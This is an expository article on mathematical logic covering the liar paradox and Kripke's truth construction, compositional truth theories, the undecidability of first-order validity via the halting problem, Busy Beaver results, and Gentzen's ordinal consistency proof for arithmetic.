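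Paradoxical sentences also cannot be identified by their wording. "Most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false" is usually an ordinary remark, but suppose Jones makes it and says nothing else about Watergate. Suppose also that Nixon's assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false, except for one more: "Everything Jones says about Watergate is true." Then each remark is true if and only if it is false.

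The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) raises a further difficulty for defenders of the hierarchy. The predicate "true at some level" seems intelligible, but allowing it would bring the paradox back, so they have to explain why nobody can use it.

### Kripke's construction

Tarski's theorem assumes that every sentence is either true or false. Kripke dropped this assumption for some sentences that contain the word "true". (Much later, researchers at MIRI tried replacing truth values with probabilities.)

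Kripke's language has a single truth predicate T, which may apply to sentences that themselves contain T. Two sets of sentences determine its meaning: T is true of the sentences in E and false of those in F. If φ is in neither, then T(⌜φ⌝) has no value. The logician Stephen Kleene's strong three-valued rules cover the compound sentences:

- ¬φ is true if φ is false, false if φ is true, and otherwise has no value.
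- φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one half is true, even if the other half has no value. It is false if both halves are false, and otherwise has no value.
- ∃x A(x) is true if some instance is true, false if every instance is false, and otherwise has no value.

The rules for "and" and "for all" follow from these. The construction starts with E and F empty. In each round one evaluates all the sentences, puts the true ones into E and the false ones into F, and begins again. Take these four sentences:

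- A: 0 = 1.
- B: A is not true, or D is true.
- C: C is true.
- D: D is not true.

C is known as the truth-teller, and D is a liar sentence. A dash in the table means "no value".

| Round | E | F | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | empty | empty | false | – | – | – |
| 1 | empty | A | false | true | – | – |
| 2 | B | A | false | true | – | – |

In round 1, B becomes true because its first half is true, even though its second half has no value. From round 2 on, the values of these four sentences don't change. C and D never get a value, because each could get one only if it already had one.

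Once a sentence has a value, it keeps that value in every later round. A disjunction that is true because one half is true stays true whatever value the other half gets, and the remaining rules are similar. Adding sentences to E and F can therefore give values to sentences that had none, but it cannot change existing values. Both sets are empty in round 0, so the sets of round 1 contain them. If the sets of one round contain those of the round before, all the earlier values survive, so the sets of the next round contain the current ones. By induction, no sentence ever leaves E or F.

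Kripke's construction has to continue past the finite rounds to handle some sentences. One example is the claim that all of the following are true: "2 + 2 = 4", "'2 + 2 = 4' is true", and so on without end. At every finite round, some members of this list are not yet in E. Kripke therefore combined the results of all the finite rounds in a round numbered ω, where the claim becomes true, and continued with ω + 1, ω + 2 and beyond. These round numbers are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. Every round that changes anything permanently adds at least one sentence. There are only countably many sentences, but the ordinals continue beyond the countable ones, so at some round nothing new can be added. For arithmetic, this happens at the first ordinal that no computable ordering of the natural numbers represents.

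The result is a *fixed point*, at which φ and T(⌜φ⌝) have the same status for every φ. The language now contains its own truth predicate. It also contains the finite part of Tarski's hierarchy, since one can define "true₁" to cover the true sentences that don't contain the word "true", and build the higher levels on that.

Other starting points lead to other fixed points. If C is put into E or F at the start, it stays there. Either value is consistent, and there is no reason to prefer one to the other. D, however, can't have a value at any fixed point. If D were in E, T(⌜D⌝) would be true and D therefore false, so D would have to be in F as well. Likewise, if D were in F, it would also have to be in E. Kripke called a sentence *grounded* if it has a value at the smallest fixed point and *paradoxical* if it has none at any, so C is neither. Whether the remarks by Dean and Nixon are grounded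 depends, as it should, on what else the two men have said.

### Revenge

Anyone who follows the construction can see that D is not true at the fixed point. But "D is not true" is D itself, which has no value, so one cannot truly state this fact in the language. Suppose one adds a predicate "gap" that is true of exactly the sentences without a value and false of all others. Now let R be the sentence "R is false or in the gap." If R is true, then it is false or in the gap. If it is false or in the gap, then it is true. Philosophers use the term *revenge* for this kind of objection, in which the notion that solved the old paradox creates a new one. Kripke conceded that the construction has to be described in a metalanguage, and wrote that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remained.

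In Kripke's defence, "gap" and "paradoxical" are philosophers' terms, so the fixed point may still be a good model of how people use "true" before they reflect on the construction. Vann McGee, Scott Soames and Terence Parsons similarly hold that the liar's failure to be true is a further fact that a truth predicate does not have to express. This is a reasonable defence of the fixed point as a model of everyday speech, but it means giving up on a language that can fully describe its own semantics.

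Hartry Field tried to build a language that could express more about its own truth than Kripke's can. In Kripke's language, if a sentence D has no truth value, neither does "if D, then D". Field added a stronger conditional and used it to define a "determinately true" operator. His language can then express that the liar is not determinately true. But "this sentence is not determinately true" requires a stronger operator, and Field's theory has infinitely many. His language does express more than Kripke's, but its series of operators looks much like a hierarchy.

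Tyler Burge and other contextualists accept the levels and regard revenge as central to the paradox. They think context supplies the subscript on "true", so the liar can fail to be true at one level and be true at a wider one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the English word need not have a hidden subscript just because one would avoid the paradox. Graham Priest instead holds that the liar is both true and false, and he rejects the rule that a contradiction implies everything. He can state the liar's status directly, but critics doubt that his language can express that an ordinary sentence is true and not also false.

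### Truth by axiom

One can also leave truth undefined, add T to the language of PA as a new symbol, and give axioms for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) compares the main systems. The simplest takes the T-sentences for arithmetical sentences as its axioms. It is *conservative* over PA, meaning it proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not already prove. But it is weak, as Tarski pointed out. It proves separately for each arithmetical sentence φ that φ or its negation is true, but it does not prove the general statement that this holds for all such sentences.

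Compositional truth (CT) therefore has general axioms about arithmetical sentences:

- An equation between numerals is true if and only if both sides are the same number.
- ¬A is true if and only if A is not true.
- A ∧ B is true if and only if A and B are both true.
- ∀x A(x) is true if and only if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true.

There are similar axioms for "or" and "there exists". CT also has the induction axiom for formulas that contain T. This allows it to carry out the obvious argument for the consistency of PA:

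1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.
4. 0 = 1 is not true, so PA does not prove it.

Gödel's second theorem does not stand in the way, because CT is stronger than PA and does not prove its own consistency.

CT⁻ is the same theory without induction for formulas that contain T. Step 3 fails in CT⁻ because "every line up to the n-th is true" contains T. In 1981 Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved that CT⁻ is conservative over PA. In some nonstandard models of CT⁻, T holds of a disjunction 0 ≠ 0 ∨ 0 ≠ 0 ∨ … whose length is a nonstandard number c. By the axiom for "or", T also holds of what remains after removing one disjunct, then two, and so on. Since c is nonstandard, these steps never reach a disjunction of ordinary length, so no contradiction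 arises.

The difference matters for deflationism, the view that truth has no content of its own and is only a convenience for generalising. Leon Horsten, Stewart Shapiro and Jeffrey Ketland argued that a deflationist's theory of truth should be conservative, a requirement that CT⁻ meets but CT does not.

### Where conservativity ends

A small addition to CT⁻ is enough to prove new arithmetical theorems. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (2017) shows that induction for formulas that contain T and have only bounded quantifiers is enough. In *Truth, Disjunction, and Induction* (2018), Enayat and Pakhomov obtained the same theory, CT₀, by instead adding the principle that a disjunction of any finite length is true exactly when one of its disjuncts is, and derived Con(PA). Cieśliński, Łełyk and Wcisło showed in *The two halves of disjunctive correctness* (2021)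 that one direction of this principle, "every true disjunction has a true disjunct", already yields CT₀, while the converse is conservative.

Logicians call the line between the two kinds of theory the Tarski boundary. Every independently studied extension of CT⁻ known to lie beyond it is at least as strong as CT₀. In 2010 Cezary Cieśliński asked on which side of the boundary we should place the principle that all instances of propositional tautologies are true, and the question is still open.

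CT⁻ still proves no new arithmetic if we add the statement that all of PA's induction axioms are true, which supplies most of step 1 in the consistency argument. Step 3 is the one that requires a stronger theory. In 2025 Bartosz Wcisło showed that the theory remains conservative even with the collection principle for formulas containing T. This principle states that if every number below some bound has a witness, a single bound covers all the witnesses. Xiong (2025), in *The Strength of Compositional Truth*, asks whether the compositional axioms or the extra induction contribute more to the new theorems, and adds two conservation results for theories without the extra induction.

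Conservative theories still differ in whether they can be translated into PA. According to *The Mostowski Bridge* (2025), one can translate CT⁻ so that its axioms become theorems of PA, but no such translation exists once one adds that all induction axioms are true.

The steps of the consistency proof are easier to separate in set theory. *Tarskian truth theories over set theory* (2026) adds a compositional truth predicate T to ZF, the standard axioms without the axiom of choice. Allowing formulas with T to define subsets of a given set is conservative over ZF. It is also conservative to assume instead that every axiom of replacement, the scheme that makes ZF strong, is true. Together, the two principles prove Con(ZF), because the first provides induction along proofs and the second provides the truth of the axioms.

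### Truth about truth

The axioms of CT concern only arithmetical sentences, so CT does not even prove that "2 + 2 = 4 is true" is true. Two natural principles for a truth predicate that applies to all sentences are incompatible: "¬A is true if and only if A is not true", and "'A is true' is true if and only if A is true". Let L be the sentence "L is not true". By the first principle, L is true if and only if "L is true" is not true, which by the second holds if and only if L is not true.

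The Friedman–Sheard theory (FS) keeps the first principle and the Kripke–Feferman theory (KF) keeps the second. The table gives their strength as how many times one would have to repeat the step from PA to CT, adding a new truth predicate each time, to prove the same arithmetical theorems. The ordinal ε₀ is the first that one cannot reach from ω by addition, multiplication and exponentiation.

| Theory | Applies truth to its own truth predicate | Arithmetical strength |
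|---|---|---|
| CT⁻ | no | PA |
| CT | no | one step |
| FS | yes | any finite number of steps |
| KF | yes | all levels below ε₀ |

FS has the compositional axioms for all sentences and two rules: from a proof of φ one may infer that φ is true, and from a proof that φ is true one may infer φ. It is a natural theory, but a 1985 result by McGee implies that it is ω-inconsistent. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence M equivalent to "not all of M₀, M₁, M₂, … are true", where M₀ is M itself, M₁ is "M₀ is true", M₂ is "M₁ is true", and so on.

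1. Suppose M fails. Then all of M₀, M₁, M₂, … are true.
2. In particular M is true. Since truth commutes with "not" and "all", this means that not all of M₁, M₂, M₃, … are true.
3. This contradicts line 1, so FS proves M.
4. By the first rule, FS proves that M₀ is true, that M₁ is true, and so on for each number.
5. But by M itself, FS also proves that they are not all true.

FS therefore has no model in which the numbers are just 0, 1, 2 and so on. Unlike PA + ¬Con(PA), it proves no false arithmetical sentences. Its false theorems are all about truth, which is still a problem for a theory of truth.

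KF turns Kripke's rules into axioms and avoids ω-inconsistency, but the logic it uses does not match the logic it describes. KF is classical, so it proves "L or not L", but it does not prove that this disjunction is true. It proves only that L and its negation are either both true or both not true. If one adds that no sentence is true together with its negation, KF proves both L and that L is not true. Volker Halbach and Horsten removed the mismatch by using three-valued logic throughout, but their theory, PKF, proves considerably less arithmetic than KF.

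Later theories have a separate predicate for sentences that are "determinate". Solomon Feferman's DT (2008) and Kentaro Fujimoto and Halbach's CD (2024) can prove that the liar is not determinate, which KF on its own cannot. But William Reinhardt and Andrew Bacon found a limit on every classical theory that guarantees T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A whenever A has some property H, such as being determinate. Let C be equivalent to "if C has H, then C is not true". If C had H, the guarantee would make C true exactly when it held. But C would also hold exactly when it was not true, which is a contradiction. So C lacks H, and C holds because its if-clause is false. The theory therefore proves both C and that C lacks H, so adding the rule that whatever it proves has H would make it inconsistent.

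## Why can no algorithm decide every logical question?

Tarski's theorem concerns truth in one structure, the natural numbers. In their 1928 logic textbook, Hilbert and Ackermann asked about truth in all structures at once. A first-order formula is *valid* if it holds whatever objects its variables range over and whatever its predicates mean. For example,

∃y ∀x R(x, y) → ∀x ∃y R(x, y)

is valid: if there is someone whom everybody knows, then everybody knows someone. The converse is not. Every number is smaller than some number, but no number is larger than all the others. The *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem") asks for a procedure that determines, for any first-order formula, whether it is valid.

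The procedure Hilbert wanted would have settled many questions outside logic. Robinson arithmetic has finitely many axioms, which can be joined into a single sentence Q, and the Σ1 sentences it proves are exactly the true ones. A Σ1 sentence φ is therefore true if and only if Q → φ is valid. The statement that Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample is a Σ1 sentence, so the procedure could have decided it by testing one formula.

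Half of the procedure existed by 1929. Gödel's dissertation showed that every valid formula has a proof, so a search through all possible proofs will eventually find one. But if the formula is not valid, the search never ends, and we can't conclude at any point that it will fail.

### What is a procedure?

Anyone who finds a decision procedure can simply present it, but a proof that none exists has to cover all possible procedures, including those nobody has thought of, so it requires a definition of "procedure".

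The primitive recursive functions do not include every computable function. One can list the definitions of those with one argument and compute g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1, where fₙ is the n-th function on the list. Since g differs from each fₙ at the number n, it is not primitive recursive, although it is computable. The same argument shows that every computable list of procedures that always finish omits some computable function. The argument fails only if the list includes procedures that do not finish on some inputs, because g can then be on the list itself, with no value at its own number.

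Church based his definition on the λ-calculus, a notation in which everything is a function. The term λx.M stands for the function that takes x to M, and one calculates by replacing (λx.M)N with M, substituting N for x. The number 2 is written λf.λx.f(f(x)), which applies a function twice. Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, identified the calculable functions with those definable in this calculus and proved that none of them decides whether the calculation with a given term can be finished. Gödel had called the identification "thoroughly unsatisfactory" when Church first suggested it to him, according to the encyclopedia article *Church Turing thesis*. Nobody doubted that Church's functions were calculable, but nobody had given an argument that they were the only calculable ones.

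The English mathematician Alan Turing supplied such an argument in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He considered a person calculating on squared paper. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, because with infinitely many, some would look almost exactly alike. For a similar reason, only finitely many states of mind matter. The person takes in a limited number of squares at a glance, and at each step changes a symbol or looks at a nearby square. The argument also works without states of mind if the person stops after every step and leaves a note explaining how to continue.

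A machine with a tape and finitely many states can do all of this. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately, leaving a blank square after each digit:

| State | Symbol on the square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | move right | 3 |
| 3 | blank | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | blank | move right | 1 |

Church's review of the paper introduced the name "Turing machine". In an appendix, Turing outlined a proof that these machines compute exactly what the λ-calculus does. The claim that Turing machines can carry out every definite method a person could follow became known as the Church–Turing thesis. It is not a theorem, since "definite method" is an informal notion, but Turing's analysis convinced Gödel. In a 1963 note, he wrote that it provided a "precise and unquestionably adequate" definition of a formal system, which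 allowed the incompleteness theorems to be stated for formal systems in general.

In 1972, Gödel objected to Turing's assumption that a mind has only finitely many distinguishable states. He argued that minds develop, so the number of states might grow without limit. This may be a reason to doubt that a machine can do everything a mind can, but it doesn't undermine the thesis, which covers only people who follow rules fixed in advance.

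### The halting problem

A number can encode each machine's table. Turing coded the first line of the table above as 3133253117, and the whole machine as a number with 47 digits. A single *universal machine* can read any machine's description from its tape and carry out that machine's steps. Machines can also take their own descriptions as input, which allows a diagonal argument.

Turing asked whether a machine will print digits forever. Textbooks now use a simpler question, the *halting problem*: does program p ever stop on input x?

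1. Suppose that a program H answers this question correctly for every p and x.
2. Write a program D that, given p, uses H to find out whether p halts on input p. If the answer is yes, D goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, D halts.
3. Run D on its own code. If D halts, then H answers yes, so D loops forever. If D does not halt, then H answers no, so D halts.
4. Both cases are impossible, so there is no such program H.

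The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove that many particular programs never halt, and if a program does halt, they can find out by running it.

### From a machine to a formula

To get from halting to validity, take a machine M that starts on a blank tape with squares 0, 1, 2 and so on. (If M needs an input, it can begin by writing it.) Let Qᵢ(t, x) mean that at time t the machine is in state i at square x, and let Sⱼ(t, x) mean that at time t square x contains symbol j, with 0 for a blank. The following premises describe M:

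- The first two axioms of PA, which ensure that different numerals stand for different times and squares.
- The starting position, Q₁(0, 0) ∧ ∀x S₀(0, x).
- One formula for each instruction. "In state 1 on a blank, print symbol 1, move right and go into state 2" becomes

∀t ∀x [Q₁(t, x) ∧ S₀(t, x) → Q₂(t′, x′) ∧ S₁(t′, x) ∧ U(t, x)],

where U(t, x) is short for the statement that every square other than x keeps its symbol from time t to time t′.

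Let F be the formula "if all these premises hold, then ∃t ∃x Qₕ(t, x)", where h is the halting state.

Suppose M halts after three steps. In any structure that satisfies the premises, the starting position and the instructions determine the state and the tape at times 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and at time 3 M is in state h. The conclusion therefore holds in all such structures, so F is valid. Now suppose M never halts. When the predicates have their intended meanings over the ordinary numbers, the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so F is not valid. A procedure for deciding validity would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

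Church had submitted his own proof six weeks before Turing. In *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, he started from a system with finitely many axioms that can express the problem he had already proved unsolvable. He combined the axioms into one formula U and showed that testing whether the system proves a formula amounts to testing whether pure logic proves an implication from U. For this he needed the system to be Σ1-sound, and Bernays had already proved that systems of that kind are.

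### Incompleteness without a Gödel sentence

Gödel's first theorem follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Let T be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic to verify any finite run of a program. If T were complete, an algorithm could decide whether T proves a sentence φ by searching through all proofs until it found one of φ or ¬φ. If T were also Σ1-sound, it would prove "p halts on x" exactly when p halts on x, so this search would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so a Σ1-sound T cannot be complete.

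A different program, E, lets us drop the assumption of Σ1-soundness, as Rosser did. Given a program p, E searches for a proof in T of "p outputs 0 on input p" or of its negation, and outputs 1 if it finds the first and 0 if it finds the second. If T is complete, E always finishes, even on its own code, and either output there makes T inconsistent. If E outputs 1, T proves that the output is 0, but T also proves that the output is 1, because the run can be checked in T. If E outputs 0, T proves both that the output is 0 and that it is not.

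*Gödel Second Incompleteness Theorem by Turing Machines* gives a similar proof of the second theorem. A program searches for a proof in T that the program never halts, and halts if it finds one. If it did halt, T would prove both that it halts and that it never does. T can carry out this reasoning, so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove that the program never halts. The program would then find that proof and halt, so T would be inconsistent.

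### What algorithms can decide

The arithmetic of addition and the theory of the real numbers are complete, so the search just described decides them. Presburger and Tarski also gave more direct methods, which remove quantifiers one at a time. Over the reals, for example,

∃x (x² + bx + c = 0) is equivalent to b² ≥ 4c.

Removing the last quantifier leaves only a calculation with particular numbers. Tarski's method works for every *real-closed field*, that is, every ordered field that satisfies the same first-order sentences as the reals. To eliminate quantifiers in arithmetic with addition only, one must first add statements about remainders to the language, so that ∃y (x = y + y) can become "x is even".

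Even when an algorithm can decide every sentence of a theory, it may be too slow to be practical. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every decision procedure for Presburger's arithmetic needs at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps for some sentences of length n, where c is a positive constant.

Parts of pure logic are decidable too. If a formula has no equality sign and its only predicates are k one-place predicates, then the only relevant fact about an object is which of those predicates apply to it. There are 2ᵏ possible combinations, so it is enough to check structures with at most 2ᵏ objects. In 1928, Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel found another decidable class, the formulas ∀x₁…∀xₘ ∃y₁…∃yₙ A, where A has no quantifiers, constants or function symbols. If such a formula fails in some structure, it fails because of m particular objects, and it still fails after one removes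 all the others. It is therefore enough to check structures with at most m objects. But if the quantifiers are unrestricted, a single two-place predicate is enough to make validity undecidable.

No algorithm can decide even whether an arbitrary polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Hilbert asked for such an algorithm in the tenth problem on his 1900 list. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that for every program there is an equation of this kind that has a solution if and only if the program halts. Tarski's method does decide whether such an equation has a solution in real numbers.

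### Small machines and set theory

The Busy Beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting machine with n states and two symbols takes when it starts on a blank tape. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem for these machines. It would give the value of S(n), and any n-state machine still running after that many steps will never halt.

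The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves with the proof assistant Coq that S(5) = 47,176,870. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. General methods handled all but 13, which needed individual proofs that they never halt. One of the 13 settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors to the project completed a version in the proof assistant Lean in July 2026, and one of them translated most of it with the AI model Claude. The sixth value is unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, finding it would require solving a problem similar to the Collatz conjecture, which concerns the long-run effect of repeating a simple arithmetic rule.

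For large enough n, ZFC cannot determine S(n). A machine can go through all proofs in ZFC and halt if it finds one of 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC does not prove that. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson presented a machine with 7,910 states in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). It relies on a result by Harvey Friedman that has no published proof. The record was 432 states in August 2025. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four people, some working with AI models, reduced it to 215 in ten days in October 2026. ZFC therefore cannot determine S(215), though it can determine S(5). Aaronson conjectures that ZFC cannot determine S(20) and that PA cannot determine S(10).

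The true value of S(215) would settle whether ZFC is consistent. PA together with the statement of that value proves Con(ZFC), because the proof only has to trace the machine for that many steps and verify that it has not halted.

In November 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026) described on Mastodon a machine with 192 states that halts exactly if New Foundations, another set theory, is inconsistent. This improves the record for PA, which does not prove New Foundations consistent, but not the record for ZFC, which does.

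### Computers and the cost of computation

Historians disagree about how far the universal machine influenced the first stored-program computers, which keep their instructions in the same memory as their data. Jack Copeland and Davis think the influence was large. Their evidence includes a 1972 letter in which the physicist Stanley Frankel recalled that von Neumann had urged him to read Turing's paper in about 1943 and had credited Turing with the fundamental idea. Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley instead trace the design to the engineers of the ENIAC computer, who needed a way to supply instructions at electronic speed. Von Neumann's 1945 report on ENIAC's successor, the EDVAC, made the design widely known and does not cite Turing. Although Frankel's letter strongly suggests that von Neumann admired the paper, it is weak evidence that he drew on it when designing the EDVAC. The evidence of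 influence is much stronger for the ACE, a computer that Turing designed in 1945 and described as a practical version of the universal machine.

The definition of an algorithm also gave rise to computability theory, which classifies unsolvable problems by whether a solution to one would make another solvable. Complexity theory later studied how many steps the solvable ones require. Gödel anticipated its central question in a 1956 letter to von Neumann. An algorithm can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most n symbols by checking every string up to that length. Gödel asked how fast the number of steps must grow with n. If it grew only in proportion to n or n², he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, even though the Entscheidungsproblem is unsolvable.

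In today's terms, this is close to asking whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question is still open, but in October 2026 an OpenAI algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis held that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps to solve 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to n letters satisfies a propositional formula of a certain simple form. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that, but not nearly slowly enough to give comparable algorithms for all of NP. The algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every assignment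 unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ letters and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

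## How did Gentzen prove arithmetic consistent after Gödel?

Gödel's second theorem rules out a proof of Con(PA) in PA or any weaker theory, and a proof in a stronger theory such as CT will not persuade anyone who doubts PA. That leaves theories that prove some statements PA does not but lack some of PA's theorems. Gerhard Gentzen, who had begun his doctorate in Göttingen under Bernays, published a consistency proof in such a theory in 1936. The theory consists of PRA and the principle that certain sequences of finite expressions cannot decrease forever.

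In 1932–33 Gödel and Gentzen had already independently translated PA into Heyting arithmetic, which has the same axioms but no law of excluded middle. The translation replaces "A or B" with "not both not-A and not-B", and "some x has the property" with "not every x lacks it". It turns any proof of 0 = 1 in PA into one in Heyting arithmetic, so PA is consistent if Heyting arithmetic is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, this was a surprise, because Hilbert had thought that indirect existence proofs were the part of arithmetic that needed securing. The translation was enough to establish PA's consistency for anyone who trusted intuitionism, but Gentzen wanted a proof from "an even more evident position".

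### Ordinals below ε₀

After the finite ordinals 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The limit of these towers is ε₀, the first ordinal with ω^ε₀ = ε₀. Every ordinal α between 0 and ε₀ has exactly one *Cantor normal form*

α = ω^α₁·k₁ + … + ω^αₙ·kₙ,

where α > α₁ > … > αₙ and the coefficients k are positive whole numbers. The exponents are smaller than α and have normal forms of their own, so after finitely many steps only finite numbers remain. An example is ω^(ω+1) + ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1.

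To compare two ordinals, one reads their normal forms from the left until they differ. The ordinal with the larger exponent at that point is larger or, if the exponents are equal, the one with the larger coefficient. If one form is the beginning of the other, the longer one is larger. For example, ω² is larger than ω·1000 + 5. A program can make this comparison, and one can reason about it in PRA. Chow (2018), in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, writes these ordinals as nested lists of brackets to make clear that they involve no infinite objects.

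A strictly descending sequence of such ordinals must end. From ω, the next term is some finite number n, which can be arbitrarily large, and at most n steps remain. From ω·2, one can drop to ω + n, take n steps down to ω, and then choose another finite number. The general proof is by induction on the number of levels of exponents. Suppose that every descending sequence with fewer levels ends. In a descending sequence at the next level, the leading exponent never rises, so it eventually stops changing, and so does its coefficient. The rest of the expression keeps descending, so its leading exponent, which is smaller, also eventually stops changing, and so on. If the sequence never ended, these final exponents would form an infinite descending sequence with fewer levels, which contradicts the assumption.

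### A sequence that has to reach zero

The English logician Reuben Goodstein turned these descents into statements about whole numbers in 1944. Write a number in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in powers of 3 in the same way, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and continue. Replacing the base with ω gives each value an ordinal. Starting from 3:

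| Base | Value | Written in that base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first step, 2 + 1 becomes 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals fall even while the value stays at 3. Since ordinals cannot fall forever, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The sequence that starts from 4 continues with 26, 41, 60 and 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

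### The sequent calculus

In his thesis Gentzen designed a system of logic in which one can see what a proof uses. Its lines are *sequents* such as A, B ⇒ C, D, which means that if everything on the left holds, then something on the right does. The empty sequent, with nothing on either side, therefore expresses a contradiction. Derivations start from sequents of the form A ⇒ A. Each logical sign has rules for introducing it on the left and on the right. With Γ and Δ for lists of formulas, two of the rules for "and" are:

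- From Γ ⇒ A and Γ ⇒ B, infer Γ ⇒ A ∧ B.
- From A, Δ ⇒ C, infer A ∧ B, Δ ⇒ C.

In these rules, every formula above the inference survives below it, either whole or as part of a larger one. The exception is the *cut* rule, which corresponds to the use of a lemma:

- From Γ ⇒ A and A, Δ ⇒ C, infer Γ, Δ ⇒ C.

Here A disappears from the conclusion. Gentzen's main theorem, *cut elimination*, states that every derivable sequent has a derivation without cuts. If a cut removes A ∧ B just after the two rules above introduced it, one can instead cut Γ ⇒ A directly against A, Δ ⇒ C, which gives the same conclusion using a simpler formula. In other cases one moves the cut upwards until it meets a starting sequent A ⇒ A, where it is unnecessary. Removing cuts can make a derivation much longer. *The art of ordinal analysis* (Rathjen, 2006) explains that, in the worst case, each level of complexity in the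 cut formulas raises the height of a derivation from n to 4ⁿ.

The consistency of pure logic follows at once. A cut-free derivation of the empty sequent could contain only empty sequents, but every derivation starts from sequents of the form A ⇒ A.

Gentzen had hoped to treat arithmetic in the same way, but by early 1933 he saw that he could not. A proof in PA may apply induction to a complicated formula and then remove that formula with a cut. Such a cut cannot in general be replaced by simpler ones, and the induction formulas can be arbitrarily complicated.

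### The consistency proof

Gentzen therefore looked for a weaker kind of simplification. The version he published in 1938 has four steps.

1. Assign to every derivation D in PA an ordinal ord(D) below ε₀.
2. Define an operation R that turns any derivation of the empty sequent into another derivation of the empty sequent, with ord(R(D)) < ord(D).
3. If PA proved a contradiction by some derivation D, then ord(D), ord(R(D)), ord(R(R(D))) and so on would descend forever.
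4. No sequence of ordinals below ε₀ does that, so PA is consistent.

One of the simplifications in R shows why the ordinals have to be infinite. If a derivation uses induction only to reach F(5), one can replace the induction with five cuts that lead from F(0) to F(1), from F(1) to F(2), and so on. The new derivation may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller, because Gentzen's assignment gives an induction more weight than any finite number of such cuts, much as ω is larger than 5.

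Both ord and R are primitive recursive, and PRA proves the inequality in step 2. Only step 4 goes beyond PRA. Logicians usually state the extra principle as *quantifier-free induction up to ε₀*: if A(α) holds whenever A(β) holds for all β < α, then A(α) holds for all α < ε₀. Here A must be a formula that a calculation can check.

The German logician Kurt Schütte later found a version of Gentzen's proof that explains where ε₀ comes from. He replaced induction with the *ω-rule*, which infers ∀x F(x) from the infinitely many premises F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. Derivations become infinite trees whose heights are ordinals, and a proof in PA becomes a tree of height ω + m for some finite m. Cut elimination still works, but removing one level of complexity from the cuts raises the height from α to ω^α. After all k levels are removed, the height is below some finite tower of ω's. Since k has no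 upper limit, ε₀ is the first ordinal above all the heights that can occur.

Gentzen reached this proof in stages. In September 1935, Bernays and Gödel discussed a version from that year while sailing to America, and wrongly thought it assumed the fan theorem, a principle of intuitionistic mathematics. Gentzen responded by rewriting the proof to use induction up to ε₀. In 1940 Ackermann reproduced the result using Hilbert's epsilon terms, and so gave the termination proof for arithmetic that he had failed to find in the 1920s.

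### How far PA itself can go

Gentzen's theory does not prove all of PA's induction axioms, and PA does not prove induction up to ε₀, because it would then prove its own consistency. So neither theory contains the other, and Gentzen's proof does not violate Gödel's theorem. Gentzen's theory is still stronger in the sense that one can translate PA into it so that every theorem of PA becomes a theorem of Gentzen's theory, but no such translation exists in the other direction.

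PA nevertheless proves transfinite induction up to each ordinal below ε₀. Call a formula A *progressive* if A(α) holds whenever A holds of every ordinal below α. Let A⁺(α) be the formula "for every β, if A holds of every ordinal below β, then A holds of every ordinal below β + ω^α". If A is progressive, so is A⁺. To see this, suppose that A⁺ holds of every ordinal below α and that A holds of every ordinal below β.

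- If α = 0, then β + ω^α is β + 1, and A(β) holds because A is progressive.
- If α = γ + 1, applying A⁺(γ) n times extends A from β to β + ω^γ·n. Ordinary induction on n covers every n, and these ordinals approach β + ω^α.
- If α is a limit, every ordinal below β + ω^α is already below β + ω^γ for some γ < α, and A⁺(γ) covers it.

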